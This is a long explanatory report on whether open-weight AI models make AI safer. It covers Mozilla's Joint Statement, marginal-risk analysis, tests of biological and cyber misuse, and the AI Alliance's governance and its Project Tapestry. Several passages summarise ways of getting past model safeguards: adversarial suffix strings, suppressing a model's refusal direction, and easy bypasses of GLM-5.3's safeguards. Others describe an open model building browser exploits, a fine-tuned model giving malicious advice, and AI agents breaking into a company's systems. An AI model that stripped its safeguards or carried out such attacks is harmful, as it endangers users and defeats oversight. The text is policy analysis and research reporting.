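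Signatories of Mozilla's statement disagreed about the executive order. Surman and François welcomed it. AI as Normal Technology's *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, by Narayanan and his co-authors, noted that the order required no licences and concluded that on balance it seemed to be good news for people who favour openness. Platformer quoted their complaint that it demanded too little transparency from developers. Mensch and LeCun, who had also signed Mozilla's statement, signed a letter against the order within days. Ben Horowitz, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, later called parts of it, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). All of them could sign Mozilla's text because it took no position on any particular rule.

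Members of the two groups have since signed the same letter. According to The State of AI, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face signed a letter in favour of open weights in July 2026. Microsoft, which had been on the closed side in 2023, also signed. Amodei replied much as the closed side had in 2023. He accepted that open models widen access and competition, rejected the claim that they make AI safer, and asked for mandatory safety tests on any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

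## Does public access make AI models safer, as the Joint Statement claims?

The signatories of the Joint Statement wrote that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and left readers to work out why. Their text and the advocacy around it contain the pieces of an argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. When anyone can inspect a technology, more people find its flaws and somebody fixes them, as happens with open-source software.
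2. Independent researchers learn more about what AI models can do, and what harm they cause, if they have the weights.
3. It would be dangerous for a few companies to have sole control of powerful AI, and open weights disperse that control.
4. These gains outweigh the extra harm that malicious or careless people do with open models.
5. Therefore public access makes AI safer.

Mozilla's Joint Statement touches on scrutiny, research and concentrated power. It does not compare the gains from public access with the harms, so its conclusion that public access makes AI models safer does not follow.

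### How outsiders fix software

A programmer outside an open-source project can look for faults by reading its source code or by running a tool that feeds the program strange inputs until it fails. When she finds a fault, she traces it to particular lines and reports it privately to the maintainers. They rewrite the lines, check that the program still works and send out an update, which most users' machines install automatically.

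Security work on Mozilla's own browser, Firefox, is good evidence for open code, but the AI models that searched it for flaws did not need to be open. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla classed 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025, and sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Its engineers later did similar work with a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the engineers' position had changed enormously within a few months, partly because they had learned to filter out false alarms. Both models were closed, and Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

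Weights are much harder to inspect than code, because you can't read any of the billions of numbers in a model, alone or in groups, as a rule such as "refuse to write malware". Someone who downloads a model can test its behavior, but a customer of a closed model can do much of that too. Fixing a model is also less certain than fixing code. Retraining it to stop one kind of bad answer may not work when users word the request differently, or may make the model worse at something else.

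The comparison between AI models and open-source software fails most clearly on who uses the flawed version. When Firefox has a security hole, people with the old version want the update because they are the likely victims. Someone running an old version of a model may be the attacker and, as Seger and colleagues had pointed out, would rather keep that version.

The comparison holds better for faults that hurt a model's users. If an open model is biased against some job applicants, or if a malicious email can take over an assistant built on it, the company using the model has a strong reason to switch to a corrected version. The comparison also holds for the ordinary software around a model, such as the programs that test it and the filters that screen its output.

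### Which research needs open weights?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest academic case for open weights. It argues that some research on security, safety and interpretability (how a model produces its outputs internally) is impossible without the weights. Nine of its 25 authors are among the 82 names that Mozilla displays under the Joint Statement.

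In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that adding a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request could make a model comply. They found the strings by calculating how small changes to the text would affect the output of Vicuna, an open model built on Meta's LLaMA. This calculation requires access to the model's weights. The same strings often worked on closed models too, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so research on an open model exposed a weakness in closed ones.

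In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity. When they suppressed that direction, the model answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. The finding showed developers how shallow refusal training can be, and it also let anyone with the weights remove the refusals with little computation. Researchers still disagree about how far developers can prevent such tampering.

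A company could in principle have let outsiders do either study on a closed model by giving them the necessary internal measurements through a research service. Anthropic's staff did ambitious interpretability work on the closed Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, though outsiders could not repeat it. Other research needs even less access. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues made their main discovery through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

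Letting researchers test models without the developer's permission is a stronger reason for open weights than technical necessity. In the summer of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, without needing Z.ai's permission. To measure the full ability of American closed models, it used versions with some of the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. A graduate student usually can't arrange the access that a government agency can, and a company that grants access can also refuse it to a critic.

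Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers also retire models regularly, which prevents others from repeating experiments on them. But they don't think weights are enough for every purpose. Researchers also need the training data to find out whether a model picked up a bias from it or had already seen the questions in a test, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish that data.

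Open weights have therefore helped safety research, and some of that research also benefited closed models. But the studies by Zou and Arditi used models much less capable than the best of their time. Once researchers have one good open model, they learn less from the next release, except about behaviour that appears only in more capable systems.

### What do open weights disperse?

The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do for all its users. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread this decision among many people, who can adapt a model to a language, profession or set of values that the developer neglected. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which Britain announced at Bletchley under an earlier name, adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open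 Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can rely on an open model because its provider can't change or withdraw it.

Few organizations still have the means to make such models. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia chips. At $1.80 an hour, the rental price in February 2024, that comes to about $6 million. They expected open models to increase competition among the companies that build products on them, but thought they were unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few suppliers of chips and computing. Closed developers also collect their users' conversations and feedback, which they can use to improve the next model. Developers that release their weights generally receive much less of this data.

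Running the best open models takes money too. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most advanced data-centre chips. Ordinary people get comparable ability later, since according to a list of findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within about a year. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

Open weights spread the use and adaptation of AI much more than its production, although new companies have come close to the leaders. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet it produced what CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model of June 2026. But Z.ai was not a community project. Investors valued it at about $65 billion that July, and its users depend on it for the next version.

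Whether dispersing power makes AI safer depends on which danger matters most. Dispersal reduces the risk that a few companies will control what people read, which LeCun feared, but it also gives more small groups the means to attack a hospital's computers. The signatories used "safer" to cover both risks.

### Marginal risk

Whether the gains outweigh the harms depends on the marginal risk of open models, which Kapoor and colleagues examined for deliberate misuse. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

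marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't.

An open model may give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. If the same information is on the internet, the model could add almost no risk, however alarming its answers look.

They proposed six steps for estimating the difference. An analyst should specify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, then describe the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst should then present evidence of the risk that open models add, assess how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

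Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse, one each on spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to their targets), cybersecurity, disinformation, biosecurity, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven were incomplete. The four on spear-phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity lacked any evidence of marginal risk. The cybersecurity study, the paper by Seger and colleagues, also did not set out the level of risk without open models. An incomplete study could not show on its own that open models had made society less safe, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that it was not necessarily wrong.

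They also assessed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people to be considerable, because people had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, at little cost and with documented victims. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, where no company could enforce rules on their use. By early 2024, then, researchers sympathetic to openness had found a kind of harm that open release made worse.

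How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Compared with a closed model, it adds only the risk that the closed model's safeguards would have prevented, and Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that those safeguards work. Almost any single release adds little risk compared with the open models already in circulation, but this comparison can mislead because many small increases may add up to a large one without any release looking dangerous.

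The paper also acknowledges that its framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and that it leaves out scenarios in which AI takes control from people. It concludes that the research available in early 2024 could not establish the size of most misuse risks. Advocates sometimes wrongly treated this as a finding that the risks were small.

### Evidence on biological weapons

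*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test models for biological misuse. Researchers can give the model an automated test, such as one with 322 questions on practical laboratory virology, ask experts to probe it, or run an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without the model's help. Uplift trials come closest to measuring marginal risk. The paper describes the whole field of testing as immature and often opaque.

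*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights in August 2025. The company's researchers acted as a capable attacker might and trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat, with access to a web browser. For cyber attacks, they trained it on puzzles in which the solver must break into a system. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it was right to test the model that a malicious user could make rather than the one it planned to release.

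CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not score the answers for accuracy, so the result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than those American models, but not that its answers would help anyone make a weapon.

Evidence about AI in general suggests that an attacker needs more than information. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists scores on the virology test of about 30% for a 2024 model and about 52% for a 2026 model. But it also reports that AI helps people much more with information than with carrying out the whole process, where the effect was low and uncertain. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors still lack expertise and struggle with the physical work, while organised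 groups can pool their skills and turn better information into capability.

None of these studies compared people using open weights with people using a closed model on a complete laboratory task, so the marginal risk of open models in biology remains unmeasured. The evidence so far does not confirm the worst fears of 2023, but it gives little support to the Joint Statement either, because the protection in this area comes mostly from the difficulty of laboratory work, which does not depend on public scrutiny of models.

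### Evidence on cyber attacks

The evidence on hacking is stronger and less favourable to the claim. AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a person with some technical background could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier.

AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $85 on Claude Opus 4.5. Safeguards did little to hinder the attacks. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do to a well-protected company.

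CAISI found a similar gap in the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused when testers asked it to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It was less capable at this than the best closed models. On a test using 41 flaws in the Chrome engine that runs web programs, it earned 21% of the points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

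Z.ai released GLM-5.3 that August, after training it to find vulnerabilities. Researchers at the security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result they had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models and gains from this comparison, but assessing marginal risk requires it. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders.

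The most concrete demonstration involved Mozilla's own software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI exploited the delay between Mozilla publishing a fix in Firefox's code and users receiving it. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. It broke all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

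Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole project, including setting up a realistic test environment, cost more than $100,000. Spending a similar sum on attacking Chrome achieved nothing. The team's attacks on the newest versions relied on a further flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed in the release of 27 October.

That experiment complicates the comparison with open-source software, even within software security. Open code let outsiders find a flaw and Mozilla repair it, as advocates of openness would expect. But an attacker could also use the published fixes to locate flaws, and an open-weight model made it cheap to exploit them before users had the update. Ament and colleagues advised projects to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. They used the model through commercial services, none of which stopped them, so a closed model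 with equally weak safeguards would have been just as useful, though its owner could have tightened those safeguards afterwards.

Tests of a model's hacking ability do not measure the harm it causes in the world. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, which shows interest but no particular attack. In early autumn, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who advocates open models, argued that there was "little public evidence that much has changed." At the end of October, after a surge in reports of serious software flaws, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted that he was nervous about it. He noted that the Firefox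 exploit was only one step in an attack, since a hacker would still have to get victims to visit the page.

Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But people disagree about whether defenders' AI will generally outmatch attackers'.

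The newer evidence on hacking weakens the 2023 claim. When Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated vulnerability-finding as low, they knew of no case in which malicious users had done it successfully with open models. They also explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between them. In late 2026, defenders with access to the best closed models still had better tools. But the assumption about balance looks much less secure now that a freely available model can build working browser exploits for $1,000.

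### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards. Estimates of its size vary with the test. AISI and CAISI have measured it, and Epoch AI has done so several times, most recently for hacking, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 sets of tests and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

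| Source | Date | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | General, public tests | 4 to 6 |
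| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | General, secret tests | 8 to 10 |

AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. The other figures don't show a steady trend. Open models do worse on private tests, probably because developers can train a model to answer questions they have seen. CAISI noticed a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

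All of these estimates are under a year, as is the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This lag helps the advocates' case in one respect, because an open release seldom introduces a new ability, and defenders may have had months to prepare with a closed model. But in 2023 advocates could also argue that open models were too weak to do much damage, and that argument no longer holds for hacking.

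### The Columbia Convenings

Mozilla continued to work on the claim after the Joint Statement. In 2024 it held two meetings with Columbia University, the Columbia Convenings. The first addressed what openness means for AI, a question the statement had left open. Its proceedings, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), came out in May, with LeCun, Surman and Lambert among the authors. The paper describes openness separately for each component, so a developer can be open about its weights and closed about its training data. It also presents marginal risk and the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues, and reports that evidence on many of the risks was lacking.

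The second meeting, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, was about safety. More than 45 people took part, including staff of Meta, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the US AI Safety Institute, and the French government co-sponsored it. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024), they produced a research agenda with five tracks. One was on definitions of harm, and participants doubted that any model could be "safe" in every setting, because safety depends so much on how people use it. Another was on safety tools for open models. A third was on filters for harmful content, which participants found too centred on Western countries and languages. The fourth was about how an AI agent's harmless-looking actions could combine into a harmful one, with examples such as an agent that chooses a babysitter. The last was about giving affected communities a say in how developers build and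 test AI.

The proceedings appeared the following June as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). Its 20 authors included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Hugging Face and the AI Now Institute.

The agenda changed the claim into one that is easier to defend. In 2023 the signatories said that public access makes technology safer. A year later the participants asked what people would have to build so that others could use open models safely. Better filters and tests would help the "ill-equipped developers" mentioned in the Joint Statement, such as a small company that wants to deploy a model responsibly but doesn't know how. They would do much less about the "malicious actors" in the same sentence, because a criminal running a private copy will not install a filter. Mozilla's summary of the meeting proposes no criteria for deciding when a developer should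 keep its weights private.

### Helping research and releasing a model

The Joint Statement's wording conflates the claim that openness helps safety research with the claim that releasing a particular model is safe. The evidence supports the first claim, which is about what many people learn from many models over the years. Only evidence about the particular model's weights can support the second. A researcher whose career was built on open models can therefore consistently oppose the release of the next one.

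*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes open-weight models as a source of benefits and treats methods for making them safer as a priority. It also warns that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards. To identify these models, it recommends testing what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

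Z.ai, a developer committed to open release, had to deal with the second claim in practice when it released GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access under controlled conditions. After it published the weights, researchers at Anthropic found the safeguards easy to bypass.

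## What is the AI Alliance, and what has it done?

The AI Alliance is an international group of companies, universities and research bodies that develops open AI software and argues for open AI in public policy. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023, five weeks after Mozilla published the Joint Statement. At first it had no board and no legal form of its own. It now consists of two American non-profits and has more than 200 member organisations. It is trying to train a shared AI model across several countries.

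### The founding partners

The AI Alliance's founding announcement listed 57 partners and collaborators, of which 25 were companies and 18 were universities. The other 14 included CERN (the European particle-physics laboratory), the Cleveland Clinic, non-profits such as the Linux Foundation, and two US government agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation.

The companies included long-established computing firms such as Intel, Oracle and Dell, and younger ones such as Hugging Face and Stability AI, whose business depended on open models. A few of the companies were not independent of each other, since IBM owns Red Hat, and Travis Oliphant founded and ran both Quansight and OpenTeams. IBM and Meta announced no entry requirement, such as having published a model's weights. Some partners had only a loose connection with the group. For example, the director of the National Science Foundation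 described his agency's part as a partnership through a government pilot that supplies researchers with AI resources, which does not amount to endorsing a view on regulation.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia were missing from the AI Alliance (SiliconANGLE, 2023), as was Anthropic (Lazzaro, 2023, *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*). Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research division, complained that a "very small number of institutions" had dominated the year's conversation about AI. He answered "You know who" when Weiss asked him which ones he meant (Weiss, 2023, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*).

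The list doesn't divide the industry neatly into open and closed companies. Nvidia sold chips to both, and three of its rivals, AMD, Intel and Cerebras, joined. Three people from Mistral signed the Joint Statement, but the company was not one of the 57.

### Six objectives and no definition of "open"

The founders set out six objectives for the Alliance:

- to build benchmarks, evaluation standards and other tools for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools
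- to advance open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones
- to encourage a wider range of AI chips by improving the software they depend on
- to support the teaching of AI skills and academic research
- to inform the public and policymakers about AI's benefits and risks, and about "precision regulation"
- to encourage open development through new initiatives and events

Most of the objectives concern engineering and education. The policy objective uses IBM's term for application-level regulation, so the Alliance, unlike the Joint Statement, leaned towards one side of the regulatory dispute from its first day.

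The founders also had a fairly specific idea of safety. They pointed to existing toolkits for explaining a model's outputs, protecting privacy, testing for unfair treatment and resisting inputs designed to fool a model. These toolkits help a careful company make its product behave well. That September, Seger and colleagues had recommended finding out what a criminal could do with a model before publishing its weights, but this was not among the Alliance's objectives for its members. According to Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023), the Alliance was relying on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit on its founding list, to keep open models away from bad actors. Critics told Axios that acceptable-use policies were not enough to stop malicious users.

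The Alliance did not define "open". Sriram Raghavan, a vice president at IBM Research, told Lazzaro that it had no position yet and that a working group would develop one. He thought there were different grades of openness, and that the Alliance might classify them and decide what had to be open in every case. The plan was reasonable, since a developer can publish weights and withhold training data, but it was also convenient for Meta. That summer, researchers had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and a scale with several grades would have a place for such a model.

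Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, described an even looser commitment. On his account, a company could belong to the Alliance and keep all its models closed. He said in his launch statement that shared tools and knowledge could help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". He told Axios that Meta's priority was more open collaboration in research, whether or not that led to more open models.

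The Alliance's leaders later defined openness more strictly. In mid-2026 Anthony Annunziata, the IBM executive who directed the Alliance's work, said that developers of open-weight models typically hide the training data and the process used to build them, so the models aren't truly open, according to the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*. Meta's Llama models would not have counted as open under that definition.

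### Organisations instead of signatories

IBM and Meta recruited organisations to the Alliance, whereas Mozilla collected signatures from individuals, most of whom named an employer for identification. LeCun's signature on the Joint Statement did not commit Meta to anything, and Cornell's membership of the Alliance did not commit its professors to any opinion about AI policy. It would therefore be a mistake to add the two lists together as a measure of support for open models.

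The statement's signatories and the Alliance's members overlapped very little. LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, and Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation had signed the statement, and their employers joined the Alliance. So did the computing college of the University of California, Berkeley, where another signatory, Deborah Raji, worked. None of the 82 signatories Mozilla displays listed IBM as an employer. Neither Mozilla nor EleutherAI, whose head had signed the statement, was among the Alliance's 57 launch partners.

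The statement was complete when it was published, apart from new signatures, but the Alliance was meant to continue, so it needed money, staff and a way to make decisions.

### From working groups to two non-profits

The founders promised a governing board and a technical oversight committee but had not yet set up either. Gil told Weiss they had concentrated on building the coalition and agreeing on its objectives, and that the eventual structure might include a separate non-profit. Until then, the Alliance operated through working groups. Members could start a project, run it themselves and let others join. All Things Open's conference session *Introducing the AI Alliance* (2024) listed six areas of work that closely matched the original objectives: advocacy, trust and safety, applications and tools, foundation models, hardware, and skills.

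Eighteen months after its launch, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two organisations, whose names have since changed more than once. One is a research and education laboratory under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities. Donations to it are tax-deductible, but the law limits how much it may lobby. The other is an advocacy association under section 501(c)(6), which covers trade associations and lets them lobby freely for their industry's common interests.

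Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta, whom the Alliance did not name, were the founding co-chairs of the boards of both the laboratory and the association. The laboratory's other directors came from ETH Zurich, MLCommons (which runs widely used AI benchmarks), Common Crawl (which archives web pages that developers use as training data) and the data company BrightQuery. The association's other directors came from the software companies Aitomatic and ServiceNow. A steering committee with representatives of 20 member organisations continued to advise on the choice and progress of projects.

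In June 2025 the Alliance called the laboratory a registered 501(c)(3) organisation, but the laboratory's application for recognition was still pending with the tax authority in November 2026, according to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page. Donors therefore could not yet be certain that their gifts were tax-deductible.

### What members pay for

Dues fund the advocacy association. The AI Alliance offers four levels of membership but does not publish their prices on its membership page. A company at the top level, Platinum, gets a seat on the committee that steers policy, and Gold members can vote for that committee. The two lower levels offer working groups, publicity and events, but no seat or vote. One is for companies with more than 100 people, and the other is for start-ups, small businesses and non-profits linked to the industry.

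The association plans to spend the dues on a publicity campaign, written explainers, briefings for Congress and federal agencies, and a proposed national framework for AI policy modelled on the US government's 1990s framework for internet commerce. It warns members that they can't deduct as a business expense the part of their dues that pays for lobbying. Its membership appeal is much more combative than the founding announcement. In it, the association describes a "major threat" that regulation could block open-source models and calls the opposing side well organised and well funded.

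Under these rules, the companies that pay the most have the most say over policy. The association's positions are therefore not necessarily those of the roughly 200 organisations that the Alliance counts as members, many of them universities with no vote. This is easy to miss because the membership page shows that total beside the logos of the best-known companies. Before the association existed, the Alliance had already made submissions to the US government and campaigned against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most capable models.

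For 2026 the two organisations set joint targets of more than $100 million in funding and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year). That is 87.6 million chip-hours, about 27 times what Meta used to train the Llama 2 models, although the leading models have needed far more since then. The Alliance doesn't say on the page how much of either it has raised.

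### Who is in charge now

Neither founder now has a named representative on either board. The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page lists five directors of the charity: Christopher Nguyen of Aitomatic, Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, Jose Plehn of BrightQuery, and LeCun, who has left Meta and chairs a start-up called AMI Labs. It names nobody on the association's board. An earlier version of the page listed Annunziata as chairman of the charity and as the association's only named director. A still older version listed Nguyen and Plehn alongside him on the association's board. Neither version listed anyone from Meta on that board. The current page does not explain these changes.

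The association still lists Meta among its member organisations, so Meta may not have left the Alliance. IBM also has influence beyond the boards. The head of the Alliance's European work is based at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, and IBM employees helped plan the Alliance's main technical project. The new board also has a link to Mozilla through Weiss, who previously ran research and innovation there.

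### Tools, benchmarks and models

By mid-2026 Annunziata counted 205 member organisations in 29 countries and more than 100 projects. These totals are hard to interpret because much of the work belongs to individual members. The founders had already credited the Alliance with members' work in 2023, when they described it as the creators of Llama 2, Stable Diffusion and other well-known models that members had released before it existed.

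Docling, one of the Alliance's main data tools, turns PDFs and other documents into text that AI systems can use, which helps in building training datasets from scientific papers. The AI Alliance names IBM Research as Docling's principal developer. Similarly, Aitomatic helped develop SemiKong, a language model tuned for the semiconductor industry. Other projects produce models for satellite and map data, for discovering molecules, and for data that change over time, such as sensor readings. It is hard to tell which of these projects the members would have built without the Alliance.

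The association has since made the division of labour explicit by offering two kinds of project. Members keep control of "supported" projects and receive help with money, customers and publicity, while the Alliance governs and hosts "core" projects.

Evaluation work is closer to what one would expect from a coalition, because a benchmark is only useful if many developers accept it. The Alliance has published GEO-Bench-2, a benchmark for geospatial AI, and CUBE, which gives tests of AI agents a common wrapper so developers don't have to adapt each test separately. It also partnered with the National AI Research Resource pilot, the government programme through which the National Science Foundation's director had promised in 2023 to distribute the Alliance's tools.

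There is little public evidence of how many people use any of this. The Alliance reports the size of its membership and its wider community, about 50,000 people, but neither number measures whether its benchmarks changed how anyone tests models. Its published work also has little to do with the dangers at the centre of the 2023 dispute. Better benchmarks for satellite data, for example, are useful, but they can't settle whether a developer should release a model that can break into computers.

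### Project Tapestry

On 8 April 2026 the AI Alliance (2026) launched Project Tapestry, its most ambitious project, and appointed LeCun as its chief science adviser. The plan is for institutions in many countries to train a model together. It began with a complaint that the company training an open-weight model chooses the data, the design and the goals before anyone else can download it. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* quotes LeCun as saying that most of the world downloads the result while "almost no one shapes the process".

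The organisers call the aim "sovereign" AI, meaning that a country, company or community controls the AI it depends on. They argue that few countries can afford to build a leading model alone, and that people won't use a national model if it is much worse than the best foreign one. Kaushik Bhatta, who runs the Alliance's partnerships, cited the suspension of access to Fable, Anthropic's closed model, as a recent example of the risk of relying on somebody else's service.

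Developers normally train a large model in one place. Thousands of chips work in parallel and exchange results after every step or every few steps, over extremely fast connections. Institutions on different continents can't do this over the public internet, and some can't legally send their data abroad. In a reference document from May 2026, the AI Alliance (2026) describes a different method, called consortium training, which works in a cycle:

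1. Every participant receives a copy of the same base model.
2. Each one trains the whole model on its own data and its own machines, for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones and sends the differences to a central coordinator. The data stay where they are.
4. The coordinator combines the differences, updates the base model and sends it out again.

In the simplest version, the coordinator averages the changes. Suppose one of the model's weights is 0.50. Training in India raises it to 0.56, and training in Australia lowers it to 0.48. The average of these changes, +0.06 and −0.02, is +0.02, so the weight in the new base model is 0.52. The coordinator does the same for billions of weights. Tapestry's designers want to use a more elaborate method based on DiLoCo, a 2023 method in which a second training algorithm determines how much to change the shared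 model in response to the combined changes.

Each participant keeps its computers, any data it doesn't want to share, and full control of its own version of the model, which it can adapt to local languages, laws or industries. Participants choose how much data to contribute. They can publish a dataset, let the consortium train on it without redistributing it, train on it locally and send back only the weight changes, or use it only for a private version of the model.

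Private information can leak even if the data stays where it is, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and the weight changes can carry traces of them. Researchers showed in 2019 that they could reconstruct training examples from the updates that ordinary distributed training sends at every step. The designers expect a lower risk when the changes accumulate over many steps, since each example has a smaller effect on the total. Dean Wampler, the IBM engineer who helped lead the architecture, has named memorisation, differences in hardware and merging updates among the hard problems.

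### Can anyone take control of the shared model?

About 30 researchers and officials planned the project in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* lists attendees from IBM, ServiceNow and AMD, but none from Meta. It also lists someone from Nvidia, which had stayed out of the Alliance in 2023, and Jie Tang, under GLM, the family of models that Z.ai publishes.

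Nguyen, Tapestry's chief architect, told the meeting that its central principle was "anti-capture". He wanted the system's design, as well as contracts, to protect participants from losing what they had built "because somebody changed their business model or their strategy". A participant that owns its data, its machines and a full copy of the weights can leave and continue alone, which is a real advantage over renting a closed model.

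The plan protects participants less well against losing influence over the shared base. A central team decides which changes go into the base and how much weight each receives. Wampler proposed borrowing from open-source software, with reviewers for each contribution, a complete version history and the ability to undo a single participant's changes. The Alliance has also promised a board of representatives from the largest contributors. A country with little computing power could still end up with a copy of the model but almost no say in how it develops.

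Undoing a contribution would also do little once the base model is public, because copies already downloaded would keep any harmful change. The plan leaves much of the safety work to each participant, who can adapt the model as they like. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site lists provisional groups to set standards of evidence for safety claims and to preserve safeguards during training. If the project ever produced a model as capable as the best closed ones, its members would have to decide whether to publish the weights, the question that divided the industry in 2023.

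### What the first experiments found

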